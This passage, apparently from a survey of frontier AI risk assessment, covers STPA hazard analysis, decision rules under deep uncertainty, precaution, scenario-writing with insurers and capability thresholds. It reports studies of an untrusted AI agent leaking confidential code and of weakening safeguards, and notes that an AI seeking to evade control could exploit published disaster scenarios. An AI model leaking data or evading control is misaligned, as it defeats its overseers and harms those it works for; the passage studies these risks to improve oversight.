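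The committee's approval is a continuing permission, which it can withdraw. It could be unsafe in at least five ways:

| Approval is | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Given wrongly | The model can help attackers break into computers, and its safeguards do not stop them | Attackers use the model |
| Withheld | The new model fixes a security flaw in the one already online | The flawed model stays in use |
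| Given too late | The committee approves the same fix a month after attackers learn of the flaw | Attackers have a month to exploit it |
| Withdrawn too soon | Hospitals rely on the model and have no replacement yet | Patients' treatment is delayed |
| Left in place too long | The developer has received reports of serious misuse | The misuse continues |

A committee that thought of release only as a source of danger would probably have missed the second, third and fourth rows.

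A committee can wrongly approve a model even if everyone involved does their job. Suppose the testers examine the model on Monday and correctly report that its safeguards are adequate. On Wednesday the engineers fine-tune it to be more helpful, as their manager asked, which makes it less likely to refuse dangerous requests. On Friday the committee approves the model, believing that the report still describes it. An event tree with one branch for "the tests miss a dangerous ability" and another for "the committee ignores a warning" would not cover this case, however accurate its probabilities are.

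The analyst would then look for problems elsewhere in the diagram. The committee might approve a release to 200 vetted customers, but the engineers might hear only that the release was approved and put the model online for everyone. An approval might also stay in place too long because reports of misuse go to customer support, which has no way to alert the committee.

Each cause suggests a requirement. The release software could reject any version except the one the testers examined, and enforce the committee's limits on who gets access. Customer support could send serious reports straight to the committee.

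Real developers may have this kind of gap. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) used public documents to reconstruct how a typical frontier developer governs the AI agents that write its code. The documents named an executive who could authorise temporary internal use of a model before a full audit, but nobody who could restrict its use later. Developers may have given someone the authority to restrict use without publishing it.

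### Mylius's study of an AI company

In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) examined a scenario from an existing safety case sketch. An AI company uses an AI agent for research without knowing whether it can trust the agent, and wants to prevent it from leaking confidential code. Mylius identified six losses and 18 hazards, then took one loss and one hazard through the remaining steps of STPA. From the many unsafe actions found, Mylius chose four to illustrate different kinds of cause and worked out how each could happen.

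In one of the four scenarios, staff detect an attempted leak but delay the shutdown. Research leaders want to finish an urgent project, the security staff lack the authority to overrule them, and the staff wrongly believe that closer monitoring will be enough. In another, a bug disables a safeguard, and nobody notices because the design includes no check on it. Mylius also found unsafe assumptions about the reliability of human reviewers. The analysis found organisational, technical and human causes, and the safety case would need to address several of them.

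Mylius compares STPA with the workshops and expert discussions that developers mention in their safety frameworks, and argues that unstructured methods like these may miss such causes. The study is only weak evidence for this, because the safety case sketch was not meant to be exhaustive and no second team spent the same amount of time on the scenario without using STPA. Mylius accepts that other systematic methods might have found the same causes.

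A common objection to STPA is that it takes too much work. In reply, Mylius cites a trial at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects that had probably led to at least four major incidents. Mylius also expects language models to do a growing share of the work, because STPA breaks an analysis into small tasks with written results that people can check. The study does not measure how large that share could be.

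Other researchers have since tried this. Carlucci and colleagues had one instance of a language model suggest causes for each unsafe action and another group them, but they warn that this can skew which causes people consider. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes an STPA tool built on language models. The tool's developers also ran it on its own design, reasoning that a program trusted to find hazards is part of the safety system.

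### Other uses in AI

The method works best when a developer can design a hazard out. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent that reschedules meetings. A user's new appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease clashes with a work meeting, so the agent moves the meeting and mentions the appointment in its email to the user's colleagues. The calendar and email tools both work properly, but together they expose private information.

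Doshi and colleagues turned this hazard into a rule that emails must not include data that should be kept private from the recipient, and proposed that a program separate from the agent enforce it. They then had a computer check every sequence of steps up to a certain length in a simplified model of the system. It quickly found leaks when there were no such rules, but none once they were added. If a rule like this holds and the system labels private data correctly, nobody needs to estimate how often the agent would make the mistake. But they chose an agent with one narrow job because precise safety requirements are hard to write for a general-purpose one.

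Carlucci and colleagues also used a related method to study how safeguards weaken in ordinary use. In their model, one set of policies governs the programmers, the AI agent, the code reviewers and the monitoring. Under pressure to work faster, staff grant a few more exceptions, drop alerts that seem useless and let each reviewer's workload grow. Each change is reasonable, but together they weaken all the safeguards at once. The effect resembles a common-cause failure, although no component has failed. The researchers had no operational data, so they could not tell whether this happens in practice.

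### Which hazard to fix first

An STPA analysis can produce hundreds of unsafe actions and causes, more than a developer can deal with at once. Leveson and Thomas suggest ranking them by the losses they could lead to. This ranking puts a threat to life ahead of a threat to profits, but does not help a developer choose between two threats to life. Carlucci and colleagues declined to rank their findings. They said likelihood estimates based only on public documents would give a false impression of precision, and left the ranking to developers with access to incident records.

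The release committee also cannot determine from STPA whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The developer could meet every requirement from the analysis and still have a model that is too dangerous to release. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) offers prompts for finding the causes of loss of control, but says that its framework does not address whether developers should train or deploy more capable systems. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) warns that the more detailed an STPA model is, the more likely people are to assume that a system which passes the analysis is safe.

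The results also depend on the analyst's diagram. Leveson and Thomas call their four types of unsafe action "provably complete", but this applies only to instructions that the analyst has drawn. If the diagram for the release decision omits a partner company that runs the model on its own servers, nobody will ask what happens when the partner ignores a withdrawal. Carlucci and colleagues accept that different analysts would probably draw different diagrams and find different hazards. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) sets out a formal procedure for the last step that helps reviewers spot missing causes, but it would not add a partner missing from the diagram.

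Leveson answers the objection about priorities by pointing to what happens when assessors rely on bad probabilities. *Improving the Standard Risk Matrix using STPA* (2019) compares STPA with the official risk assessment of a Black Hawk helicopter. The official assessors had rated a loss of flight information on the pilots' displays as catastrophic but improbable, considering only backup hardware and careful software development. The STPA team found realistic ways for this failure to happen, and for the others that the assessors had dismissed as improbable. In another case, the operators of a new naval vessel ignored an STPA analysis, and within two months the vessel hit a nuclear submarine. Leveson says the accident sounds like one of the scenarios in the analysis.

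She calls this evidence anecdotal, and it does not include warnings that came to nothing. Her argument also depends on judgements of likelihood, since she describes the helicopter scenarios as "relatively likely" without giving a number.

Leveson proposes ranking hazards with a risk matrix that keeps the severity scale but replaces likelihood with the strength of the available controls. The strongest controls eliminate a cause, followed by designs that make the cause less common, measures that detect it and limit the harm, and finally training and procedures alone. In the release example, software that rejects untested versions would rank far above a reminder to the committee to check the version number.

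A developer can usefully rank causes by the strength of their controls before it has any failure data. But the ranking can be wrong because it doesn't account for how often each cause arises. Suppose one cause of a dangerous release arises in 1 in 1,000 releases, and training prevents half of the resulting errors. Another arises in 1 in 10 releases, and a design feature prevents 90% of the resulting errors. The first cause would look more urgent because its control is weaker, but it leads to a dangerous release once in 2,000 releases, compared with once in 100 for the second.

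### Using STPA and PRA together

A developer could instead use STPA to find scenarios and PRA to rank them. Nuclear engineers have tried something similar. *Redundancy guided System theoretic Hazard* (2024), from Idaho National Laboratory, combines a system-theoretic hazard analysis with a method for estimating how likely new software is to fail when it has little operating history. The method uses a Bayesian network and estimates of how often people make mistakes while developing software. Leveson would probably object to those estimates, but they let plant engineers compare software faults with hardware faults.

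The two approaches to AI risk already overlap. Wisakanto and another author of PRA for AI commented on a draft of Barrett and colleagues' paper. PRA for AI has assessors look for dangerous interactions between pairs of a system's aspects, while STPA has them look at interactions between people, programs and organisations. Each could therefore supply scenarios that the other lacks.

In the release example, the developer could check how many of its last 60 releases differed from the tested version. If three did, its rough estimate for that step would be 5%. It would still need to look for shared causes, such as commercial pressure that both shortens the tests and delays the withdrawal of a dangerous model. Other steps would be much harder to estimate. If the developer has never had to shut down a valuable project in an emergency, it has no record of whether its managers would agree to it.

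## The argument from deep uncertainty

Some critics conclude that nobody can put a probability on certain AI hazards, because there is no record of AI catastrophes comparable to a developer's record of its past release errors. This claim has three versions of differing strength, each with its own source in economics or policy analysis.

### Unknown odds, disputed models and unimagined outcomes

The economist Frank Knight made the mildest version of the claim in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), which is that people may know everything that could happen and still have no basis for estimating the odds. For example, a developer knows that a new kind of safeguard will either last the year or fail, but it has no past cases from which to judge how likely the safeguard is to fail.

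*Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), by the RAND researchers Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes, added disagreement about causes to the argument. Suppose one group of analysts thinks a new model will help hackers more than defenders and expects it to cause $20 billion of damage. Another thinks defenders will use it to repair their software first and expects it to prevent $5 billion of damage. Averaging the two gives $7.5 billion of damage, which neither group expects. The average also hides that the first group would restrict access to the model, while the second would give it to as many defenders as possible.

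John Kay and Mervyn King went furthest in *Radical Uncertainty* (2020), arguing that people cannot even conceive of all the events that matter. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is true of frontier AI and contrasts it with medicine. A new drug may damage the liver, but doctors can describe liver damage and count how often it follows a given dose. Many AI harms have no such description. A probability distribution assigns numbers to events that somebody can describe and tell apart, so an analyst cannot assign a probability to a harm without a description of it.

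A wider error bar works well when the odds are unknown. A developer can put the chance of failure between 1% and 40%, which shows readers how little the developer knows. When analysts disagree about the causal model, they need a separate range for each model. But they can't estimate a range for an outcome that nobody has imagined. Suppose analysts list 20 scenarios and put their combined chance at 1% to 4%. Widening the range to 0.5% to 8% better reflects their uncertainty about those 20 scenarios, but it still doesn't account for any they failed to imagine.

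The analysts could reserve another 5% for everything else, as Kaplan and Garrick proposed with their category "other". They would then need to estimate the damage. An estimate of $1 billion gives an expected loss of $50 million, and an estimate of $10 trillion gives $500 billion. Neither result would help anyone decide which safeguard to buy.

### One release decision under three rules

Some decision rules don't require probabilities. Suppose a developer has tested a new model and found nothing alarming. It can release the model to everyone, release it only to vetted customers, or hold it for a year of further tests that would reveal any dangerous ability. The losses below are invented, in billions of dollars, and include the benefits people miss while they wait for the model.

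| Option | Loss if the tests were right | Loss if they missed a dangerous ability | Expected loss | Worst loss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release to everyone | 0 | 100 | **5** | 100 | 60 |
| Release to vetted customers | 10 | 50 | 12 | 50 | **10** |
| Hold for a year | 40 | 40 | 40 | **40** | 40 |

Assuming a 5% chance that the tests missed something, a developer that wants the smallest expected loss should release the model to everyone. If it wants to minimize its worst possible loss, it should hold the model. Regret is the difference between the loss from an option and the loss from the best option in the same circumstances. If the tests missed a dangerous ability, for example, a full release costs $100 billion when holding would have cost $40 billion, a regret of $60 billion. A developer that wants to minimize its largest possible regret should release the model only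 to vetted customers.

Minimising expected loss requires a probability, but not a precise one. Full release has the lowest expected loss when the chance of a missed ability is below about 17%, vetted release when it is between about 17% and 75%, and holding the model back when it is above 75%.

Minimising the worst loss doesn't use probabilities, so it gives the same answer whether the chance of a missed ability is one in two or one in a billion. The answer depends on which possibilities the developer includes, so anyone who thinks of a worse one, however far-fetched, can change the decision.

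The regret rule's recommendation also depends on which options are listed. Suppose the developer could also publish the model for anyone to download and modify. This would bring $60 billion of extra benefits if the tests were right and cause $500 billion of damage if they were wrong. Publishing has a largest regret of $460 billion, so the rule rejects it. But missing the extra benefits now counts against the other options, and their largest regrets become $60 billion for full release, $70 billion for vetted customers and $100 billion for holding. The rule now recommends full release only because the list includes an option that it rejects.

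All three rules need the losses in the table, which may be as hard to estimate as the odds. They also need a complete set of columns, so none of them helps with outcomes that nobody has imagined.

### Plans that work in many futures

Planners use robust decision making, a method Lempert and colleagues developed, to find a plan that works acceptably in many possible futures, even if another plan would do better in the most likely one. They test each plan against a large number of plausible futures and judge it by several measures of success. Ziosi and colleagues report that planners use the method widely for climate change and disasters.

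A developer could build a simple model of misuse and run it 1,000 times, varying how quickly attackers adopt the new system, how well its safeguards work and how fast companies repair their software. Suppose the developer will accept up to $30 billion of damage. Damage exceeds this limit in 180 runs under full release and in 30 under the vetted release. The developer looks for what those 30 runs have in common. If a customer resells access in 27 of them, the developer has found a weakness in its plan without estimating how likely resale is. It can add a check on resale and run the model again.

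The 30 failures in 1,000 runs would mean a 3% chance of failure only if every run were equally likely, and nobody has claimed that. The developer also chose what to vary and by how much. If people disagree about causes, the developer can run several models side by side, which makes the method well suited to the kind of dispute that Lempert and colleagues had in mind. But the developer can't simulate a future that nobody has thought of. Ziosi and colleagues add that the method's suitability for frontier AI is largely untested. They are more sceptical of cost-benefit analysis, which some developers mention in their safety frameworks, because it deals poorly with harms that nobody can quantify.

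A plan can also change as evidence comes in. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) recommends that governments plan this way, and argues that their policies cannot depend on a single forecast of AI progress up to 2030. It proposes that they monitor capabilities, attach conditions to their controls and keep revising those controls.

In the release example, the developer could start with vetted customers and open the model to everyone after three months unless it saw signs of misuse. Suppose the delay costs $3 billion if the tests were right. If they were wrong, there is an 80% chance that a warning comes in time to limit the loss to $45 billion, and otherwise the loss is $100 billion. This plan has a lower expected loss than immediate full release once the chance of a missed ability is above about 6%. If warnings came in time in only 20% of cases, the threshold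 would rise to 21%. The value of watching for warning signs therefore depends heavily on how likely they are to appear before the damage, and for a new kind of harm there is little evidence about that likelihood either.

### Precaution and the price of delay

The precautionary principle, best known from environmental law, holds that where harm could be serious and irreversible, a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to put off preventive measures. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that this is a general principle of international law and that, together with the right to life, it obliges states to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. They accept that lawyers still debate the principle's exact scope. They also say that most experts who warn about extinction think the risk is too unclear to dismiss, not that extinction is likely.

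Their argument starts from general agreement that the risk is not zero. But nobody can show that a powerful new technology has zero chance of causing a catastrophe. To avoid forbidding all such technologies, a government would have to decide how plausible a danger must be before the principle applies, which requires judging how likely it is.

A stricter form of the principle requires anyone who wants to do something risky to prove first that it is safe. Developers would find this very hard, since their tests give only lower bounds on what a model can do. Critics object that such a rule would block too many benefits of new technology.

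In *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) use the study of complex systems to work out when precaution is worthwhile. A complex system, such as a financial market or an ant colony, has many parts that interact in ways that are hard to predict from the parts alone. They find several features of complex systems in AI. New abilities can appear suddenly, as when OpenAI's o3 solved over 25% of FrontierMath benchmark problems after earlier models had managed 2%. AI systems also learn from text that other AI systems wrote, which can compound errors. One flawed model can cause failures in every product built on it.

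When harm spreads through connected systems, it can multiply while regulators wait for better evidence, but the cost of acting early often grows only in proportion to time. Suppose testers find signs of a flaw in an automated trading tool, and a full study would take six weeks. If the flaw is real, it has already cost ten firms $1 million each, and the number of firms affected will double every week. Extra checks would stop the spread but cost $5 million a week, or $30 million over the six weeks. Without them, a real flaw would hit 640 firms by the end of the study, so acting now would prevent $630 million in losses. The checks are worth doing if the chance that the flaw is real is above about 5%.

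If the flaw instead reached only ten more firms each week, the total would be 70, and acting now would be worthwhile only if the chance that the flaw is real were above 50%. The argument for precaution is thus much stronger for an AI system connected to many others than for an isolated one, as Kolt and colleagues say. The regulator can act on weaker evidence when a system is connected in this way, but still has to estimate how fast the harm would spread and whether the flaw is more than 5% likely to be real.

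Kolt and colleagues draw three recommendations from this. Regulators should be able to act early and on a large scale, they should revise their rules as conditions change, and they should sometimes act on incomplete evidence, such as a red team's interim results. They note that early action can be easier to justify than later action, even though less is known. A lockdown, for example, does little good once a disease has spread everywhere. They also prefer open-ended standards to detailed rules that try to anticipate every case. Such standards leave room for surprises, but a regulator can also keep waiting if no trigger for action is stated.

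Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, objects more fundamentally to rules that sort AI systems into risk categories. Companies respond to the categories, for example by splitting a high-risk product into parts that each fall below the threshold, so the harm moves elsewhere. Paz wants regulators to simulate companies' responses before making a rule. The simulation could expose an obvious loophole, but it would need a model of how companies behave, and people may disagree about that too.

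### Writing the disaster before estimating it

In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter and colleagues propose shrinking the set of unimagined disasters. They divide events into those people have observed, those people have only imagined, and those that "God alone knows". They worry about what the writer Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem, the tendency to assume that the worst thing that has happened is the worst that can happen.

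Their process has six steps:

1. An agency, which could be public or private, writes a detailed account of one AI catastrophe.
2. A group of insurance underwriters estimates how likely it is and how much damage it would do.
3. Meanwhile, the underwriters update their estimates for kinds of disaster that have really occurred.
4. The agency combines all the estimates into a new figure for the risk.
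5. It publishes the account and the figures.
6. It writes another account, and the process repeats.

In one of their examples, a terrorist uses an AI system to design a nerve agent, makes it in a borrowed laboratory and spreads it on the New York subway, exposing 5,000 people. This detail is useful because it shows where somebody could have stepped in. If the AI company had reported the terrorist's requests, the authorities could have watched the laboratories.

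Carpenter and colleagues also model the benefit mathematically. A type of disaster that happens at an average yearly rate λ and does average damage ξ has an expected yearly loss of λξ. An analyst who does not speculate has only a probability π of considering it, and so underestimates the loss by (1 − π)λξ on average. If the underwriters expect a disaster to happen once in 100 years and do $50 billion of damage, the expected loss is $500 million a year. An analyst with a 20% chance of considering that disaster would underestimate the loss by an average of $400 million a year.

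This calculation measures the analyst's error against the underwriters' estimate, not against the true risk. It shows only that leaving out a disaster makes the total smaller, not that "once in 100 years" is right. The model allows for errors in the damage estimates but assumes they average to zero. If underwriters consistently overestimated vivid disasters, every round could make the total less accurate.

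Carpenter and colleagues guard against this mainly by keeping the writers and the underwriters separate. A writer may describe a scenario in which the world ends, and an underwriter can assign it a probability close to zero. This works only if underwriters become more sceptical as the scenarios become more extreme. If they are as anxious as the writers, one frightening scenario could push the total over a limit and lead a regulator to ban a useful system. In the model, this is more likely in the early rounds, when fewer other estimates offset it.

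The paper acknowledges other limits. Writers may keep inventing variations on familiar disasters. Real disasters can trigger one another, whereas the basic model treats them as independent. Publishing the accounts could give terrorists ideas, and an AI system that wanted to evade control could read them and choose something that people had not prepared for. Some accounts might therefore have to stay secret, which would make it harder for outsiders to check the estimates.

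Speculation helps people imagine disasters they had not considered. Even if the odds of such a disaster are unknown, people can then prepare for it and argue about its probability. But nobody can tell how many disasters remain unimagined. Carpenter and colleagues point out that an analyst who has worked through a long list may become overconfident and underestimate the disasters missing from it.

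### An insurance exercise for AI

The process has a precedent in American terrorism insurance. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US government created a programme to share extreme terrorism losses with private insurers. Since 2016, the Treasury has run a yearly "data call", in which it describes an imaginary attack and asks insurers what it would cost them. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, August 2026) proposes a similar exercise for catastrophic AI risk.

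In the hypothetical scenario for the 2026 data call, terrorists blow up a hijacked cargo plane over several data centres in Virginia while others attack a large cloud provider with malware. The Treasury gives insurers the coordinates of the crash and tells them to assume the cloud service is back within 168 hours. Insurers estimate the total losses and work out how much they, other insurers and the government would each pay. Estimated losses from an earlier modelled attack on nuclear power plants were more than $240 billion.

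All but the smallest relevant insurers have had to take part since 2017, and at least 90% respond. Carpenter and colleagues cite an estimate of more than 700 participants that year. A 2023 exercise at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, had 57 underwriting firms. The whole terrorism programme costs the government $4 million to $7 million a year to run, so a version for AI would be cheap to try.

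They argue that insurers could apply much of what they already know to AI risks, because an epidemic or a cloud failure does similar damage whether or not AI helped cause it. This is persuasive for attacks by people, but less so for loss of control, where the final damage might not resemble anything insurers have covered.

*Dark Speculation* also expects underwriting to calm exaggerated fears by giving less weight to the least plausible disasters. But in the terrorism exercise, insurers mainly estimate what an attack would cost if it happened, which they can do without considering whether it is plausible. The Treasury answers the first of Kaplan and Garrick's three questions by writing the scenario, and the insurers answer the third by estimating the damage, which leaves out the second, the probability. An AI version would have to ask for the probability separately, as the process in *Dark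 Speculation* does, and it is unclear whether underwriters could estimate it well.

Insurers have been cautious about AI. EconoFact reports that they lack reliable data for predicting large losses, and that OpenAI could not buy as much cover as it might need. GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy* warns that so many businesses depend on a few AI companies that one fault could lead all those businesses to file claims at once. It still expects billions of dollars of cover to be achievable by 2030 if the industry coordinates.

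Carpenter and colleagues reply that people thought terrorism was uninsurable in 2001, but that terrorism insurance is now a thriving industry. But the government pays most of the losses above a certain level, so the industry's growth does not show that insurers have learned to estimate the odds of the worst attacks. For the most extreme AI risks, even a government guarantee would be worthless. Trout (2024), who proposes a mandatory government scheme for AI disasters, notes that governments are also "judgment-proof" against existential risks, meaning they could not pay for the damage. The exercise could still help people prepare for such a disaster, but it could not put a meaningful price on it.

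### Whether anyone can avoid using odds

Defenders of probability reply that the developer must do something with its model, and that any choice implies some odds. In the release example, holding the model gives the lowest expected loss only if the chance of a missed ability is above 75%. A developer that holds the model while calling the odds unknowable is therefore acting as if they were above 75%, and its customers could reasonably ask why.

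The developer's decision to hold back the model reveals a probability only if the developer is trying to minimise expected loss. It may instead be waiting because it could not survive a $100 billion loss, or because it thinks the dollar figure understates how bad a catastrophe would be. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (Pilditch, 2024) calls the assumption that probability distributions can express uncertainty "strong and sometimes controversial", and notes critics' view that real problems are often too complicated for it. Working out the implied probability is still a useful check, since a developer that finds 75% absurd has to give another reason for waiting.

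Testers need to know less to put bounds on a probability than to give a single figure. If they can defend a range of 1% to 10%, full release has the lowest expected loss across the whole range, and a more exact figure would not change the decision. With a range of 5% to 40%, the expected loss is $5 billion to $40 billion for full release, $12 billion to $26 billion for the vetted release and $40 billion for holding. A cautious developer could choose the vetted release because its maximum expected loss is the smallest of the three.

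Wisakanto and colleagues defend their likelihood bands partly by comparing them to probability bounds analysis, an established method of this kind. Bounds are a good reply to Knight, but they need justification. If the upper bound were 80% instead of 40%, the highest expected loss from the vetted release would be $42 billion, and the cautious choice would be to hold the model.

Precaution is also hard to apply when delay is dangerous. Suppose attackers are about to get an equally capable model elsewhere, and hospitals and banks need this one to find the flaws in their software first. The loss might be $20 billion with full release, $30 billion with the vetted release and $200 billion if the developer holds the model. With this case included, holding the model has the highest worst-case loss instead of the lowest, and the vetted release has the lowest. People could therefore invoke precaution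 either to hold the model, if they worry about its misuse, or to release it, if they worry about the attackers.

LawAI, a research institute, describes a similar dilemma for governments, which could lose the benefits of AI by regulating too much or endanger the public by regulating too little. Its strategy of "radical optionality" is to aggressively adopt policies that make people safer without hindering innovation much, and to preserve governments' ability to make good decisions later. This is sensible whatever the odds are, but it does not settle cases in which safety and innovation conflict, such as the decision whether to release the model in the example.

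Supporters of PRA can favor acting on a risk even when they cannot put a number on it. Wisakanto and colleagues warn that waiting for empirical evidence before acting on AI risks creates a "systematic blind spot", and like advocates of precaution, they want assessors to leave an "ample buffer" for risks that nobody has foreseen. But an assessor has to decide how large the buffer should be, and the scenarios already identified offer little guidance about the ones that are missing.

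## Capability thresholds and risk reports used by developers and regulators

Most leading AI developers set capability thresholds and add safeguards when a model reaches one, instead of calculating how large a buffer they need. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defends a version of this practice. It argues that estimates of AI risk are too unreliable to determine whether a company should release a model, but can help the company choose its capability thresholds.

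### Limits on computing power, capability and risk

A compute threshold is a limit on the computation used to train a model. It is easy to check but only loosely related to danger, so Koessler and colleagues would use it only to identify models that need a closer look. Under the EU's AI Act, for example, a model is presumed to pose "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

Capability thresholds are more directly related to danger. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI does not release a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At Critical, it must also reduce them during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the company's first Critical rating for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, the Astra model can find unknown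 flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The rating describes this ability, but not how many people would misuse the model or how much damage they would do.

A risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of the harm itself. British nuclear regulators treat a yearly risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between those limits, a company must keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. Many industries have a similar pair of limits.

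At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, which they could define by capability or by estimated risk. Koessler and colleagues found that companies had mostly chosen capabilities, and seemed to consider whether a capability could cause large-scale harm but not how likely that harm was. The researchers warn that this can make a threshold too strict, because criminals may have no access to the model or society may have improved its defences.

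### Arguments for and against risk thresholds

The strongest argument for a risk threshold is that it applies directly to what people care about, while a capability is a proxy that may turn out to be harmless. A risk threshold also lets a company treat different dangers consistently. Suppose a company's capability threshold for hacking allows 100 expected deaths a year and its threshold for biology allows one. The company could probably save lives by moving some of its safety budget from biology to hacking, but it could not tell this from descriptions of the two capabilities. Koessler and colleagues concede that the company could get this benefit from risk estimates without setting a risk threshold.

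A threshold also commits a developer in advance. This matters because a developer that has just spent heavily on training a model has a strong reason to decide that whatever risk it finds is acceptable. A regulator that sets a risk threshold does not have to prescribe safeguards, which might soon be out of date, and can let companies find the cheapest way to meet the limit.

However, a company that cannot change the limit still has an incentive to lower the estimate. Suppose the limit is 1% and an honest estimate, made by multiplying five probabilities, is 2%. The company can no longer call 2% acceptable, but if its assessors lower each probability by 15%, the estimate falls to about 0.9%. Nobody could prove that any of the five figures was wrong.

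Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check companies' estimates or require more outside assessors. A company could also ask separate assessors about each stage of a biological attack, so that none estimates the whole risk. This would make it harder for an assessor to aim for a convenient total, although the company might still choose the assessors. A regulator might have to make its own estimates, which would take a lot of expertise.

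Their main objection to risk thresholds is that risk is hard to estimate. They cite the lack of past disasters and the split in relevant knowledge between companies and governments. Companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments have intelligence about who wants to carry out attacks and where society is vulnerable.

Some people object that general-purpose AI is like electricity, and that its makers can't foresee or be responsible for everything people do with it. Koessler and colleagues reply that courts already deal with this problem, since causing a harm is not always enough to make someone liable for it. Regulators could likewise specify which harms count, for instance by including attacks by criminals who use a model but excluding job losses.

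Any limit also implies a judgment about how much a life is worth and how cautious to be when the odds are unclear. People will disagree about these judgments, but companies already make them implicitly every time they release a model.

Koessler and colleagues conclude that risk thresholds should inform decisions but not determine them. Crossing one might oblige a company to notify its board or a regulator, or to run more tests. This is a reasonable response to poor estimates, but it gives up some of the advantage of committing in advance, because a company that may override a limit when it distrusts the estimate can also override it when the estimate is inconvenient.

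### Deriving a capability threshold from a risk threshold

Koessler and colleagues propose using risk thresholds mainly to set capability thresholds. A company would first choose a risk threshold, then model how harm could occur, and finally identify the capability level at which the risk would exceed the threshold.

Suppose it decides that a model may add at most a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of a biological attack that kills more than 1,000 people (the numbers here are invented). It estimates that five people a year would make a serious attempt with the model's help, and that one in ten of those who obtained a weapon would go on to kill that many. The added risk is therefore

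5 × (increase in each person's chance of obtaining a weapon) × 0.1

To stay within the limit, the model can raise each person's chance by at most 0.0002. Experts then estimate the increase for different abilities, much as SaferAI's experts linked benchmark tasks to probabilities:

| What the model can reliably do | Increase in each person's chance | Added yearly risk | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
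| Explain published biology | 0.00002 | 0.00001 | Yes |
| Spot mistakes in a beginner's laboratory work | 0.0001 | 0.00005 | Yes |
| Guide a beginner through the whole process | 0.002 | 0.001 | No |

The company sets its capability threshold at the ability to guide a beginner through the whole process. At that level the risk is ten times the limit, so before releasing the model, the company has to add safeguards that stop at least 90% of attempts.

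The company chooses the threshold before it knows which of its products will be affected, and when a new model arrives, it only has to test what the model can do. But the threshold is no more reliable than the estimates behind it. If 50 people a year would try instead of five, a model that can spot a beginner's mistakes would add a risk of 0.0005, and the threshold should have been one step lower. A reader who sees only the threshold can't tell whether it was set too high.

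Koessler and colleagues note that a limit covering 12 months would suit a company's yearly planning but would exclude some of the harm from biological weapons, because building one may take several years.

### The limit for rocket launches

American regulators set a numerical limit on the expected number of casualties, meaning deaths and serious injuries, among the public from a rocket launch. According to Koessler and colleagues, they once had separate limits of 0.00003 each for explosive debris, toxic gas and blast, and replaced them with a single limit of 0.0001 for all three. At that limit, 10,000 launches would be expected to cause one casualty.

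An operator can calculate this figure because it can estimate each part separately. Suppose a rocket has a 0.02 chance of breaking up in flight, and if it does, there is a 0.1 chance that the debris falls on inhabited land. The debris would injure anyone within a total area of 0.001 square kilometres, and 30 people live in each square kilometre along the route. The expected number of casualties is

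0.02 × 0.1 × 0.001 × 30 = 0.00006

This launch is within the limit. A new rocket with a 0.1 chance of breaking up would exceed it, at 0.0003, but the operator could choose a route over less land. If that cut the chance of hitting inhabited land to 0.03, the figure would fall to 0.00009.

Launch operators estimate the chance that a rocket will break up from flight records, and an operator with a new design can use the records of other new rockets. They use physics to calculate how the debris would spread and census data to estimate how many people are below. A flight lasts minutes and follows a planned route, and nobody is aiming the debris, whereas a criminal with an AI system would look for the weakest point in a target's defences.

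The limit also covers only the launch, not how someone might later use the satellite. Most of the catastrophes people fear from AI are more like misuse of the satellite than a rocket explosion.

### What the EU Code of Practice requires

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI dates from July 2025. It is voluntary, but a company that signs it can use it to show that it complies with the AI Act. The chapter on safety and security applies to models with systemic risk. For each risk, a signatory has to take these steps:

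| Part of the Code | What the company has to do | Must it give a number? |
|---|---|---|
| Risk modelling (Measure 3.3) | Model the risk with methods that are at least state of the art, building on scenarios it has already developed | No |
| Risk estimation (Measure 3.4) | Estimate the probability and severity of harm, again with methods that are at least state of the art | No, it can use words, ranges or a distribution |
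| Acceptance criteria (Measure 4.1) | Define measurable tiers of risk in terms of capabilities, including at least one that the model has not reached, and allow a safety margin | No, it may add risk estimates to the tiers |
| Decision to proceed (Measure 4.2) | Go ahead only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable | No |

The Code requires companies to estimate a probability but lets them express it in words. A company can meet Measure 3.4 with an entry such as "probability: unlikely, impact: high". The Code also gives the example of a matrix with percentages and sums in euros. Companies must use capability tiers for four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber attacks; and harmful manipulation. For other risks, they can use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

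Jackson and colleagues point out that experts do not agree on which methods are state of the art. If experts came to agree that quantitative models like SaferAI's are, signatories would have to use them, even with no change to the text. Signatories could still report the result as "moderate".

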